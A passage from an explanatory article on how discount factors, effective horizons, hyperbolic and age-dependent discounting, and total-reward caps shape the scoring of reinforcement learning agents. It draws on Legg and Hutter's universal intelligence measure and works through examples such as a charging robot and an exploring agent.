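# Discounting and reward caps in the evaluation of reinforcement learning agents: effects on exploration and long-term planning

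## How reinforcement learning agents are scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation (whatever the agent can perceive of its situation) and a reward, which is a single number. These rewards are the agent's only measure of success. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to find out which ones bring reward. An action may bring its reward much later, or may prevent later rewards.

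Delayed rewards make agents difficult to score. To combine a long list of rewards into one number, an evaluator has to decide how much a reward at step 3 counts relative to one at step 3,000. An agent that spends its early steps exploring or working through a long plan collects little reward at first. Whether it scores above or below an agent that takes the nearest reward can depend entirely on how the evaluator combines the rewards.

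A mobile robot with a low battery is next to a slow charger. There may also be a fast charger at the far end of a corridor, ten steps away. The robot's actions are to move or to plug in, and its observations are a camera image and a battery reading. The reward at each step is the charge it gains, which is 0.5 at the slow charger, 1 at the fast one and 0 while it moves. In this example, the battery is too big to fill. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed so far, such as "plug in at the nearest charger" or "try the corridor first". An episode is a single run from a start to an end point, such as one working shift, though some tasks have no natural end. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives, weighted or unweighted. Because the robot and its environment can both behave randomly, the score is normally an average return over many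 runs.

Legg and Hutter (2007) use this same loop in *Universal Intelligence*, their proposal for a general measure of machine intelligence. They point out that the goal of the task is part of the environment, because the environment determines when rewards arrive. Scoring the agent then requires adding up those rewards.

### The discounted sum

Over a shift of 1,000 steps, the slow charger gives an unweighted return of 500. A robot that walks straight to a fast charger gets nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step, for a return of 990. If the shift never ends, both returns are infinite and can't be used to compare the two chargers.

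The standard remedy is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay. With r₀ for the reward at the first step, r₁ for the next and so on, the discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 the formula is the plain sum again. In Legg and Hutter's example, where γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead.

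Raw discounted returns have an irritating property, which is that their scale moves with γ. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Multiplying by (1−γ) removes the problem:

V = (1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The weights now add up to 1, so V is a weighted average of the rewards and lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses this form. Conventions for weighting the first reward vary. Legg and Hutter use γ instead of 1, which multiplies the raw sum by γ but doesn't change the normalised score.

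The slow charger has a normalised score of 0.5 for any γ. If the robot knows where the fast charger is, going there yields no reward for ten steps and a reward of 1 on every step after that, so the normalised score is (1−γ)(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + …) = γ¹⁰. This is 0.349 at γ = 0.9 and 0.904 at γ = 0.99. The same behaviour, with the same rewards, therefore scores lower than the slow charger under the first discount factor and much higher under the second.

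### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Discounting never reduces a later reward's weight to exactly zero (unless γ is zero), so any cut-off is a convention. The most common is the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. This is the sum of all the weights, so a discounted agent gives rewards the same total weight as an agent that counts 1/(1−γ) steps in full and ignores the rest. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, in which case the agent can expect to last about 1/(1−γ) steps.

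A stricter definition of the horizon is the number of steps needed to cover half the weight. The first H steps hold a share of 1−γᴴ, which is one half when γᴴ = 1/2, or H = ln 2 / ln(1/γ). The choice of one half is arbitrary, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a horizon for any leftover share ε, as the number of steps needed to cover all but ε of the weight. For geometric discounting (a constant γ at every step), this is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up.

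| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 95% of the weight | Weight left beyond 1/(1−γ) steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 29 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 37% |

Papers use the term "effective horizon" for different quantities. In 2006 Hutter used it for the half-weight count and called 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". In 2007 he and Legg used "effective horizon" for 1/(1−γ), which is the more common usage.

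Legg and Hutter also write that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 steps ahead. This is a fine rule of thumb when distant rewards are no larger than near ones, but it is too strong if taken literally. Steps beyond the 20th still carry 36% of the total weight, and the agent would give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 3 twenty steps later (3 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1.08).

These horizons are measured in steps, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts. In the survey's example, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of 2 seconds. If an engineer makes that system decide twice as often without changing γ, the horizon shrinks to 1 second. To keep it at about 2 seconds, the engineer has to raise γ to the square root of 0.95, about 0.975. As Castro (2025) explains in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, agents that play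 Atari games usually hold each action for four screen frames, so a horizon of 100 steps covers 400 frames.

### The two jobs of discounting

Legg and Hutter observe that discounting does two separate things. It keeps an endless sum finite, and it states a preference about time.

The finiteness is pure bookkeeping. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is below 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), and the evaluator can rank the two chargers again. The preference about time is a substantive claim, that a reward now is worth more than the same reward later, and it may or may not be true of the job in question. (It applies to penalties as well. A crash 100 steps away hardly dents a return discounted at 0.95.)

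Using one discount factor both to keep the sum of rewards finite and to set how much later rewards count causes problems. An evaluator who chooses 0.99 out of habit, wanting only a finite sum, also makes a reward 500 steps away worth less than 1% of a reward today. Legg and Hutter conclude that geometric discounting turns the problem of weighing near rewards against far ones into a parameter without solving it.

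Many evaluations don't need discounting. The robotics textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that discounting is optional for a task with a fixed end, where γ can be set to 1. An evaluator who discounts a 1,000-step episode therefore can't justify it by the need to keep an infinite sum finite, and should have some reason to think that early reward is better. Endless tasks can also be given a finite score without discounting, for example by using environments with a built-in limit on total reward or by scoring the average reward per step.

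### Three places a discount can sit

A discount can be part of what the designer wants, what the learning algorithm optimises, or how the agent is scored. People switch between these without noticing, which causes a lot of confusion.

If the robot's building has a one in a thousand chance of closing at each step, charge gained early really is worth more than charge gained later, and γ = 0.999 matches the task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as the ideal case, in which the task itself determines the discount factor.

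Engineers often pick the algorithm's γ for other reasons. The same work reports that with deep neural networks, a lower discount factor gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even if the real objective is undiscounted. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) also reports that researchers have come to treat γ as a hyperparameter, a setting they adjust until training goes well. However, adjusting γ can change the agent's behaviour. In the experiments of *ProCredit* (2026), discounting during training led models to take fewer turns, and accuracy fell, mostly on the medium and hard tasks.

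The discount in the reported score need not match the one used in training. On the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for testing agents, researchers report undiscounted totals for agents that train with a discount. Castro asks that papers state both discount factors. He also points out that running one algorithm with two different values of the discount factor γ may produce two different policies, each optimal for its own γ, and that it isn't clear which is better until someone decides how to score them.

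Suppose the robot's owner cares about total charge over a 1,000-step shift, regardless of when it arrives. An engineer trains the robot at γ = 0.9 for stability. The robot learns to use the slow charger, even though the fast one is marked on its map, because at that discount the fast charger is worth 0.349 and the slow one 0.5. Its undiscounted score is 500 out of a possible 990. That score is accurate, and the training discount caused the shortfall. If the engineer instead trains at 0.999 and scores at 0.9, the robot goes to the fast charger, as the owner wanted, but scores 0.349, less than the 0.5 it would have earned at the slow one. Here the scoring discount is at fault. In both cases the score is disappointing, and the evaluator can't tell from it alone which discount to change.

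### Exploration and long-term planning

So far the robot has known where the fast charger is. Walking to it is long-term planning, because the robot loses ten steps of charge in return for a gain it can count on. When an agent explores, it gives up reward to learn something, and it may learn that there was nothing to find.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the corridor has a fast charger. If the corridor is empty, the robot walks the ten steps back and uses the slow charger from step 20 onwards. The expected score of exploring is then ½γ¹⁰ + ½ × 0.5γ²⁰.

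| γ | Slow charger at once | Known fast charger, ten steps away | Explore the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.349 | 0.205 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.389 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.904 | 0.657 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.740 |

At γ = 0.95 the score favours the long plan and penalises the exploration, although the distance and the prize are the same. The reverse can happen at γ = 0.9 if the uncertain fast charger is in a cupboard one step away, again at even odds. Looking inside then scores ½γ + ½ × 0.5γ², or about 0.65. That is more than the slow charger scores, while the known fast charger ten steps away still scores less than the slow one. An evaluator who has checked that long plans score well has therefore learned little about whether exploration does.

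The score also depends on when it is measured. If the evaluator records only episodes run after learning has finished, the score leaves out any reward lost to exploration during training, but it still reflects the delay in a long plan. According to Castro, Atari results are usually averaged over episodes throughout training, so they include the reward lost to exploration.

A large discount factor (γ) makes a long path worth taking once an agent knows about it, and it makes information more valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will explore. Hutter cites a result about bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. For any γ below 1, the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, given the agent's initial beliefs, can still get stuck on an inferior machine. Teaching material sometimes conflates exploration with long-term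 planning. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that a large discount factor such as 0.99 encourages a robot to explore and then find the best path.

### Three kinds of reward cap

Discounting limits a return by shrinking its later terms. An evaluator can also limit the rewards or their total directly, and "reward cap" can refer to any of three ways of doing this. With a summable total, the designer builds the environment so that the total reward it ever gives is at most a fixed amount (1 in Legg and Hutter's version). A score ceiling does not change the environment but sets a level above which further reward no longer raises the reported score. Reward clipping limits each reward to a fixed range, commonly −1 to 1 in Atari training. Castro notes that the agent then cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

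## Deciding how much later rewards count

The robot's walk to the fast charger takes only ten steps. Legg and Hutter give an example with a longer wait and a smaller gain. Agent A quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step and sticks with it. Agent B spends its first 80 steps trying out actions to see what they lead to, earning 0.2 a step on average. From then on, it can earn 1.0 at every step.

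After 100 steps A has a return of 90 and B has 36 (80 × 0.2 plus 20 × 1.0). B is 80 × 0.7 = 56 behind after step 80 and then gains 0.1 on A at every step, so it takes another 560 steps to catch up, at step 640, when both agents have 576. Legg and Hutter write that after 1,000 steps the second agent will be doing much better than the first. By then B earns more per step, but its total is only 4% higher, at 936 against 900.

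Without discounting, then, a test shorter than 640 steps puts A first and a longer test puts B first. With discounting, the run can be endless and the discount factor γ decides the matter. A's normalised score is 0.9 for any γ. For B, the first 80 steps hold a share 1−γ⁸⁰ of the total weight and all the later steps together hold γ⁸⁰, so its score is

0.2 × (1−γ⁸⁰) + 1.0 × γ⁸⁰ = 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Share of weight after step 80 | Score of A | Score of B |
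|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 2% | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 85% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 92% | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The two agents' scores are equal when γ⁸⁰ = 0.875, or γ ≈ 0.9983, so raising γ from 0.998 to 0.999 reverses their ranking. At 0.99, A scores much higher.

### The break-even discount factor

The same calculation works for any agent that gives up reward now for a steady gain later. Suppose exploration lasts m steps and costs c per step, compared with a short-sighted policy that never explores. From then on the exploring agent earns g more per step than the short-sighted one, for ever. The difference between their normalised scores is

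−c(1−γᵐ) + gγᵐ = (c+g)γᵐ − c

Exploration is therefore worthwhile only if γᵐ is greater than c/(c+g), so the break-even discount factor is the m-th root of c/(c+g). For agents A and B, c is 0.7, g is 0.1 and m is 80, so γ⁸⁰ must be greater than 0.875, as before. For the robot that knows where the fast charger is, c and g are both 0.5 and m is 10, so the break-even discount factor is 0.933. This is why the walk was worth less than the slow charger at γ = 0.9 but more at γ = 0.95.

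| Cost and gain per step | 10 steps of exploration | 80 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, g = 0.7 | 0.812 | 0.9743 | 0.99792 |
| c = 0.5, g = 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.9914 | 0.99931 |
| c = 0.7, g = 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.9983 | 0.99987 |

Exploring for 1,000 steps is worthwhile only with a γ of nearly 0.998 or higher, even when exploration loses little reward and the later reward is large. With B's losses and gains, exploring for that long requires an effective horizon of about 7,500 steps.

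An evaluator can choose γ without finding the roots. Without discounting, the gains from exploration make up for the reward lost to it after m(1 + c/g) steps, which is 640 for B. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), at B's break-even discount factor is almost as long, about 600 steps. The evaluator can therefore calculate the undiscounted number of steps and choose a γ whose effective horizon is at least that long. This γ is never below the break-even value, because the effective horizon at break-even is never longer than the undiscounted number of steps.

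The rule assumes that the gain is certain and lasts forever. An agent that may find nothing needs a higher γ or a larger gain. If the test stops after N steps, the condition becomes (c+g)γᵐ − gγᴺ > c. With N = 1,000, B's break-even γ rises from 0.9983 to 0.9989. If N is below 640, B loses at every γ, because discounting can only reduce the weight of the late steps, when B is ahead.

### Weights that don't shrink by a constant factor

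Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure of intelligence, but discounting by γ gives a different measure for each value of γ. They also objected to any fixed horizon, because some task will always need a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess.

A discount function can be any rule that gives each step a weight. Hutter compares five such functions. In the table, k is the step number, counted from the start of the agent's life. The last two columns give the two usual measures of a horizon. For geometric discounting, the last column is 1/(1−γ).

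| Discount function | Weight of step k | Total weight from step k on | Steps holding half of that total | Total divided by the weight of step k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m−k+1 | (m−k+1)/2 | m−k+1 |
| Geometric | γᵏ | γᵏ/(1−γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 1/(1−γ) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | k+1 |
| Power (ε above 0) | 1/k^(1+ε) | about 1/(εk^ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about k/ε |
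| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln²k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about k ln k |

(The names vary. Legg and Hutter call a weight of 1/k² "near-harmonic, or quadratic", while Hutter's earlier table keeps the two apart.)

The finite discount weights all rewards equally up to a deadline, so the horizon shrinks as the deadline approaches. Under geometric discounting the horizon stays constant, and in the other three rows it grows. In the quadratic case, each weight 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so adding up the weights from step k onwards cancels everything except 1/k. The total from step 2k onwards is 1/(2k), which is half as much, so the k steps starting at step k make up the other half. The agent's horizon at step k is therefore k steps, which means that at step 10,000 it is 10,000 steps.

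Quadratic and power weights remove a choice that an evaluator often can't make well. With a deadline m or a geometric horizon 1/(1−γ), the evaluator has to pick a number of steps before knowing how long the worthwhile plans in an environment are. Quadratic weights have no such parameter, and the parameter ε in power weights only sets the ratio of the agent's horizon to its age (three at ε = 0.5, for example). If the agent runs for long enough, a plan of any length fits within its horizon. Hutter finds it natural for the horizon to grow with age, since people aged k years seldom plan for more than about the next k years.

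Growing horizons also help in the bandit problem, where an agent choosing among slot machines can settle permanently on an inferior one if its γ is any constant below 1. Hutter reports that under quadratic discounting, the optimal policy performs as well in the long run as if it had known the payouts from the start. Hutter also proves that discounted value and average reward converge to the same limit whenever both converge.

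### Where the score starts

Quadratic weights look like good news for agent B, but scored from step 1 they are about as harsh as γ = 0.95. The first step alone holds half of all the weight. The first 80 steps hold 1 − 1/81, or 80/81, and everything after them holds 1/81. B's score is therefore

0.2 × 80/81 + 1.0 × 1/81 = 17/81 ≈ 0.21

against 0.9 for A. If the evaluator starts scoring at step 81 instead, B gets 1.0 and A still gets 0.9.

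The horizon is very short for a new agent and grows with age. Suppose an agent can do the 80 steps of exploration at any time, with the same loss and the same gain. If it starts at step k, the share of the remaining weight that comes after the exploration is k/(k+80). This share replaces γᵐ in the break-even rule. It exceeds 0.875 only when k is greater than 560, so an agent that starts exploring before step 560 scores lower than one that never explores.

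Waiting longer raises the score further, and the best plan under these weights is to earn 0.9 a step until about step 1,159 and then explore. Scored from step 1, this plan gets 0.90004, while an agent that never explores gets 0.9, a difference too small for any real evaluation to detect. The weighting does favour far-sighted behaviour in an agent that has already run for many steps, but this barely affects a score computed from step 1.

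Starting the score later leaves out what the agent did before that point. If scoring starts at step 81, B gets the same score as an agent that earned nothing in its first 80 steps, or one that did serious damage during them. An evaluator who uses a growing horizon should therefore report the score from more than one starting point. In this example, the score from step 1 reflects the full loss from exploring, and the score from step 81 shows the result of that exploration.

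### Plans that last

Depending on the discount function, the plan with the highest discounted return at step 1 may no longer be the best when the agent reaches step 81 and returns are scored from there. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call a discount function time-inconsistent if the best plan changes in this way as time passes.

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow thirty days later, they take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+κt), produces this reversal. With κ = 1, the distant $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the distant $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so waiting seems better. After thirty days, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55.

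As Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) explain in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, preferences can reverse under hyperbolic discounting because an extra step of delay doesn't always have the same effect. At κ = 1, the first step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2, while the tenth multiplies it by 10/11. Under geometric discounting, every step multiplies it by γ. The choice between a reward of 100 and a reward of 110 one step later then depends only on whether 110γ is more than 100, so it is the same whether the first reward is due today or in a month.

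In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only consistent rule among those that weight a reward purely by how far ahead it is. Under such rules, which Lattimore and Hutter call sliding discounts, the agent applies the same list of weights at every step, starting from the current one. Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to discounts that can change with the agent's age. They prove that an agent's plans hold in every environment exactly when the weights it uses at any later step are proportional, for all remaining rewards, to those it used at step 1. Multiplying all the remaining weights by the same number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans. If the proportions change, the agent will reverse its preference between some earlier reward and some later one.

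Strotz's result follows from comparing the weights at successive steps. With a sliding discount, moving forward one step shifts the list of weights by one place. If the shifted list must be proportional to the old one, each weight must be the same multiple, γ, of the weight before it. An appendix to the robotics paper *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) gives the continuous version, in which the weight after a delay t must be e^(−λt) for some constant rate λ. For steps of length h, γ is then e^(−λh).

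All five discount functions in Hutter's table pass Lattimore and Hutter's test if k keeps counting from the agent's first step. Quadratic weights are consistent because the reward at step 1,000 always has the weight 1/(1,000 × 1,001), no matter when the agent is planning. Restarting the count at every step turns the quadratic discount into a sliding one and makes it inconsistent. The agent that planned to explore at step 1,159 would then never explore, because the best time to do so would always be 1,158 steps away. With a running count, it explores at step 1,159 as planned.

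Lattimore and Hutter give a smaller example with the same result. At each step, an agent may wait or take a single reward and finish. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Suppose the agent counts only the current step and the next one, both in full. At the first step it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 next, so it waits. At the second it waits again for 3/4, and it continues this way forever without taking a reward. An agent with geometric discounting eventually stops waiting, because each wait multiplies the reward's value by γ while the improvement in the reward gets smaller. At γ = 0.9, it takes the 3/4 at the third step.

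Rolling windows of this kind are common in practice, for example in chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble seems rare in game-playing, presumably because few games have rewards that improve with every delay. They also prove that if an agent's discount weights change only slightly from step to step, as they do through rounding errors, the loss from changing plans is small. Cutting off a consistent discount far enough ahead is also fairly harmless.

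One safe alternative is a fixed end date, so that the same rewards count throughout the agent's life. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agent a set lifetime for this reason, and contrasts it with a fixed-size window that slides forward. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the agent looks 100 steps ahead at step 900 and 50 steps ahead at step 950, but the end point stays the same. The designer has to know the lifetime beforehand.

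An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for this by treating its later selves as other players in a game and choosing the best action given what they will do. In the waiting example, such an agent does get a reward, but Lattimore and Hutter find two equally stable solutions. The agent is ready to stop at every odd step in one and at every even step in the other. The first gives a reward of 1/2 and the second 2/3. An evaluator would then have no single best score to compare an agent with, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent discounts.

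A discount function needs more than consistency to be convenient to train with. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman recursion, in which the value of a situation is the next reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) separates two properties that geometric discounting combines. First, discounts multiply, so the discount from Monday to Wednesday is the discount from Monday to Tuesday times the discount from Tuesday to Wednesday. Second, the discount depends only on the length of the delay.

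If the weights depend on the agent's age, the recursion still works, but the best action depends on the time as well as the situation. A sliding hyperbolic discount applies the same weights to future rewards at every step, but the recursion fails. Without access to a step counter, an agent evaluated with quadratic weights may be unable to choose the behaviour that the score rewards. Earlier work on hyperbolic discounting had trained agents whose policies ignored the time, and Moghimi and colleagues found that agents with time-dependent policies did notably better on Atari games.

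Moghimi and colleagues also show that discount functions can't always be ranked by how far-sighted they are. In their grid world, an agent chooses among six exits at increasing distances. If it considers only the average payoff, the two nearest exits are the best. The nearest is worth 20 on average, and the next, two moves further on, is worth 35. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.8, the farther of the two is better, at 17.9 against 16, while under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1, the nearer is better, at 10 against 8.75. But when they made the agent risk-averse, it chose a later exit under hyperbolic discounting than under geometric discounting. Hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly afterwards, so which agent looks farther ahead depends on where the rewards are.

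### When later rewards should count for less

So far discounting has mostly got in the way of agent B. There are jobs for which B deserves its low score.

The clearest case for discounting is a task that may be cut short. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes how to turn a discounted problem into an undiscounted one. The designer removes the discount and adds a final state that gives no reward and that the agent enters with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 1−γ, the chance that the agent is still running after t steps is γᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gave to the reward at that point. The expected undiscounted return therefore equals the expected discounted return in the original problem.

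At γ = 0.99, this means a 1% chance of shutdown after each step. B finishes its 80 steps of exploration in only 45% of runs. Runs last 100 steps on average, and the average total reward is 90 for A and about 56 for B. A user who faced that risk would be right to choose A. The break-even discount factor of 0.9983 corresponds to a shutdown chance of about 1 in 600 per step, which an evaluator can compare with how often the real job is interrupted. If it is interrupted about once every 2,000 steps, γ should be 0.9995, and B wins with a score of 0.97.

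The risk should be counted only once. If the simulator already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the run at each step, and the evaluator also discounts at 0.999, the effective discount factor is 0.998. That halves the horizon to 500 steps. In the two-agent example, this turns a win for B into a loss.

The shutdown risk is often unknown. For this case, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* draws on a 1998 result by Sozou. If the risk per unit of time is a known constant λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which gives geometric discounting. If λ is unknown and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs is 1/(1+κt), the hyperbolic formula. Other beliefs about the risk lead to other discount functions. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine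 learning, describes a general pattern in which a wide spread of possible risks makes the discount rate fall with delay, so long waits lose less value.

The reason is that an agent that has already lasted a long time is probably in a safe environment. Under Sozou's assumptions, an agent that has survived for a time t has an even chance of surviving at least another t + 1/κ. Its horizon should therefore grow roughly in proportion to its age, much as it does under quadratic weights, though here the evidence of safety justifies the growth, not just convenience. The agent's plans are also consistent, because the formula includes the time it has survived. The reversals in the money example happen because the hyperbola restarts each day, which ignores the time already survived.

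Some jobs lose value when delayed, even if nothing can interrupt them. Money received early earns interest, and Lattimore and Hutter note that geometric discounting models a fixed interest rate. A forecast or a repair may be worth less the later it comes. If a result loses half its value every T steps, the matching γ is the T-th root of 1/2, or 0.993 for T = 100. B scores higher than A only if a reward takes more than about 415 steps to lose half its value. A γ chosen this way is easier to defend than one chosen because it is a round number, since someone who knows the job can judge whether 415 steps is plausible.

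A plain sum, by contrast, puts no value on speed. Hutter illustrates this with the waiting game, in which the reward for acting rises towards 1 the longer the agent waits. Over a lifetime of m steps, the policy with the highest total waits until step m to act. As m goes to infinity, the best time to act is postponed indefinitely, so an agent that maximises the limit never acts and gets nothing. It needs some penalty on delay to make it act.

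The environment can impose that penalty without a discount. Lattimore and Hutter, crediting Legg and Hutter, observe that it can express both a preference for early reward and the risk of waiting. A designer can make the environment give smaller rewards as time passes, or end the run at random, and leave the rewards unweighted in the evaluation. This allows much more varied preferences than any list of weights, such as a deadline for one task and none for another. A discount, however, lets the evaluator set explicitly how short-sighted the agent should be and adjust that setting without rebuilding the environment.

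## Capping the total reward

Legg and Hutter replaced the discount factor in their measure of intelligence with a limit on the total reward that an environment can give, so that they would not have to choose a value of γ. The relative weight of early and late rewards then depends on the environment.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight each environment μ by its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, the agent's universal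 intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. One with a 20-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 30-bit program. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, so agents that start by assuming simple patterns do well on average. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic learner that records which action paid best after each observation scores higher. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition of intelligence, not as a practical test.

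The sum only works if V is finite. If an environment gave an agent a reward of 1 per step forever, Υ would be infinite. Almost any agent would collect endless reward in some environment, so almost all agents would have the same infinite score. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only reward-summable environments, where the total reward never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does. V is then the undiscounted sum of the rewards. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) also add up to at most 1, so Υ can't exceed 1.

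In Legg and Hutter's view, the rewards in an environment with a capped total already include a preference about time. Some environments give most of their reward early and others give it late. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the universal intelligence measure in effect covers every computable way of distributing reward.

### Whether a cap is realistic

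Chess easily satisfies the cap if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The cap seems odder when the environment is the whole universe, which has no obvious reason to stop rewarding an agent at a fixed total. Legg and Hutter (2006) respond in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the universe doesn't give out rewards. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans the body does the interpreting, as when a person feels pain on touching something hot. Legg and Hutter don't want the agent to control its own reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum forever. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and issues the rewards. The cap would be a rule for this goal system, which they treat as part of the environment only for simplicity.

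For the charging robot, the goal system is the software that turns a battery reading into a reward. If a shift lasts 1,000 steps, the designer can cap the total reward by dividing every reward by 1,000. The slow charger then gives a total of 0.5, and walking to the known fast charger gives 0.99. These totals are the plain sums divided by 1,000, so the cap doesn't change the ranking when the length of the run is known.

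This reply shows that a designer can always impose a cap, but the capped reward may still describe the job incorrectly. If the shift never ends and each unit of charge is worth the same to the robot's owner, any reward with a finite total will undervalue later units. Legg and Hutter mention geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to keep the total bounded, but this brings back the discount that the cap was supposed to replace.

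### The discount inside the environment

Hernández-Orallo, in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (2010), objects to the cap because it can build a discount into the environment. A designer can make any environment reward-summable by dividing the reward at step i by 2 to the power i. He argues that averaging over all environments doesn't remove this discount, because averaging is basically the same as dropping the cap and choosing the discount function at random, with simpler functions more likely.

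Legg and Hutter's 2006 paper gives an example of two agents whose ranking depends on how long they run. At each step, an agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. One agent always chooses at random. The other chooses 0 for the first 100 steps, then 1 until step 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent does better at first, the other does better in the medium term, and in the long run both earn the same average reward per step.

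This environment can give a reward of 1 per step forever, so its total reward exceeds the cap. If the designer fixes this by halving the reward scale at each successive step, the random agent scores 0.5 and the other agent about 10⁻³⁰. If the designer instead divides the first 5,000 rewards by 5,000 and sets all later rewards to zero, the random agent still scores 0.5, but the other agent scores 4,900/5,000 = 0.98. Both versions are reward-summable, and the designer's choice between them determines which agent scores higher.

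Supporters of the cap accept this description. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a bounded total and explicitly delegates any discounting to the environments. This is useful in a general definition because each environment can have its own time scale, such as a longer one for chess than for tic-tac-toe. But it makes the discount harder to find when judging an evaluation, because a single γ appears in the description of the method, whereas twenty environments may have twenty different reward schedules in their code. Evaluators who use capped environments should publish these schedules.

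### Early actions and fast learning

Hernández-Orallo also claims, without proof, that in the overwhelming majority of reward-summable environments the first actions matter far more than the rest, and that an agent typically spends them exploring. He thinks a gentler discount doesn't solve the problem, because as a run gets longer, some initial group of actions, whether dozens or millions, still gets most of the reward.

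In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing at step k gives no reward, but the agent slides down at step k+1 and receives 2^(−k−1). An agent that always rests earns 1/16, or 0.0625, in total. An agent that climbs whenever it can earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. If an agent rests for ten steps and then climbs at every opportunity, it earns about 0.0628, barely more than if it had never climbed.

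Legg and Hutter have a partial defence, because they see fast learning as part of intelligence. They write that their measure does not depend on how much computation an agent uses but does test how quickly it learns from past data. On this view the late climber deserves its low score, since a single climb would have shown it that sliding gives more reward than resting.

This defence works if a better agent could have learned sooner. But some environments take 80 steps to explore, however good the agent is. If the rewards halve at every step, everything after step 80 is worth about 10⁻²⁴, so an excellent explorer and a hopeless one can get practically the same score, and any difference comes almost entirely from their first few guesses. Legg and Hutter would defend some of this too, because they think an intelligent agent without enough experience should fall back on good prior assumptions.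 But an evaluator still learns very little about exploration from such an environment.

Legg later acknowledged a similar problem with geometric discounting. He and Veness note that it gives the least weight to the later steps, when an agent has probably learned the most. Their practical test uses undiscounted trials of fixed length.

### Agents that gain by running longer

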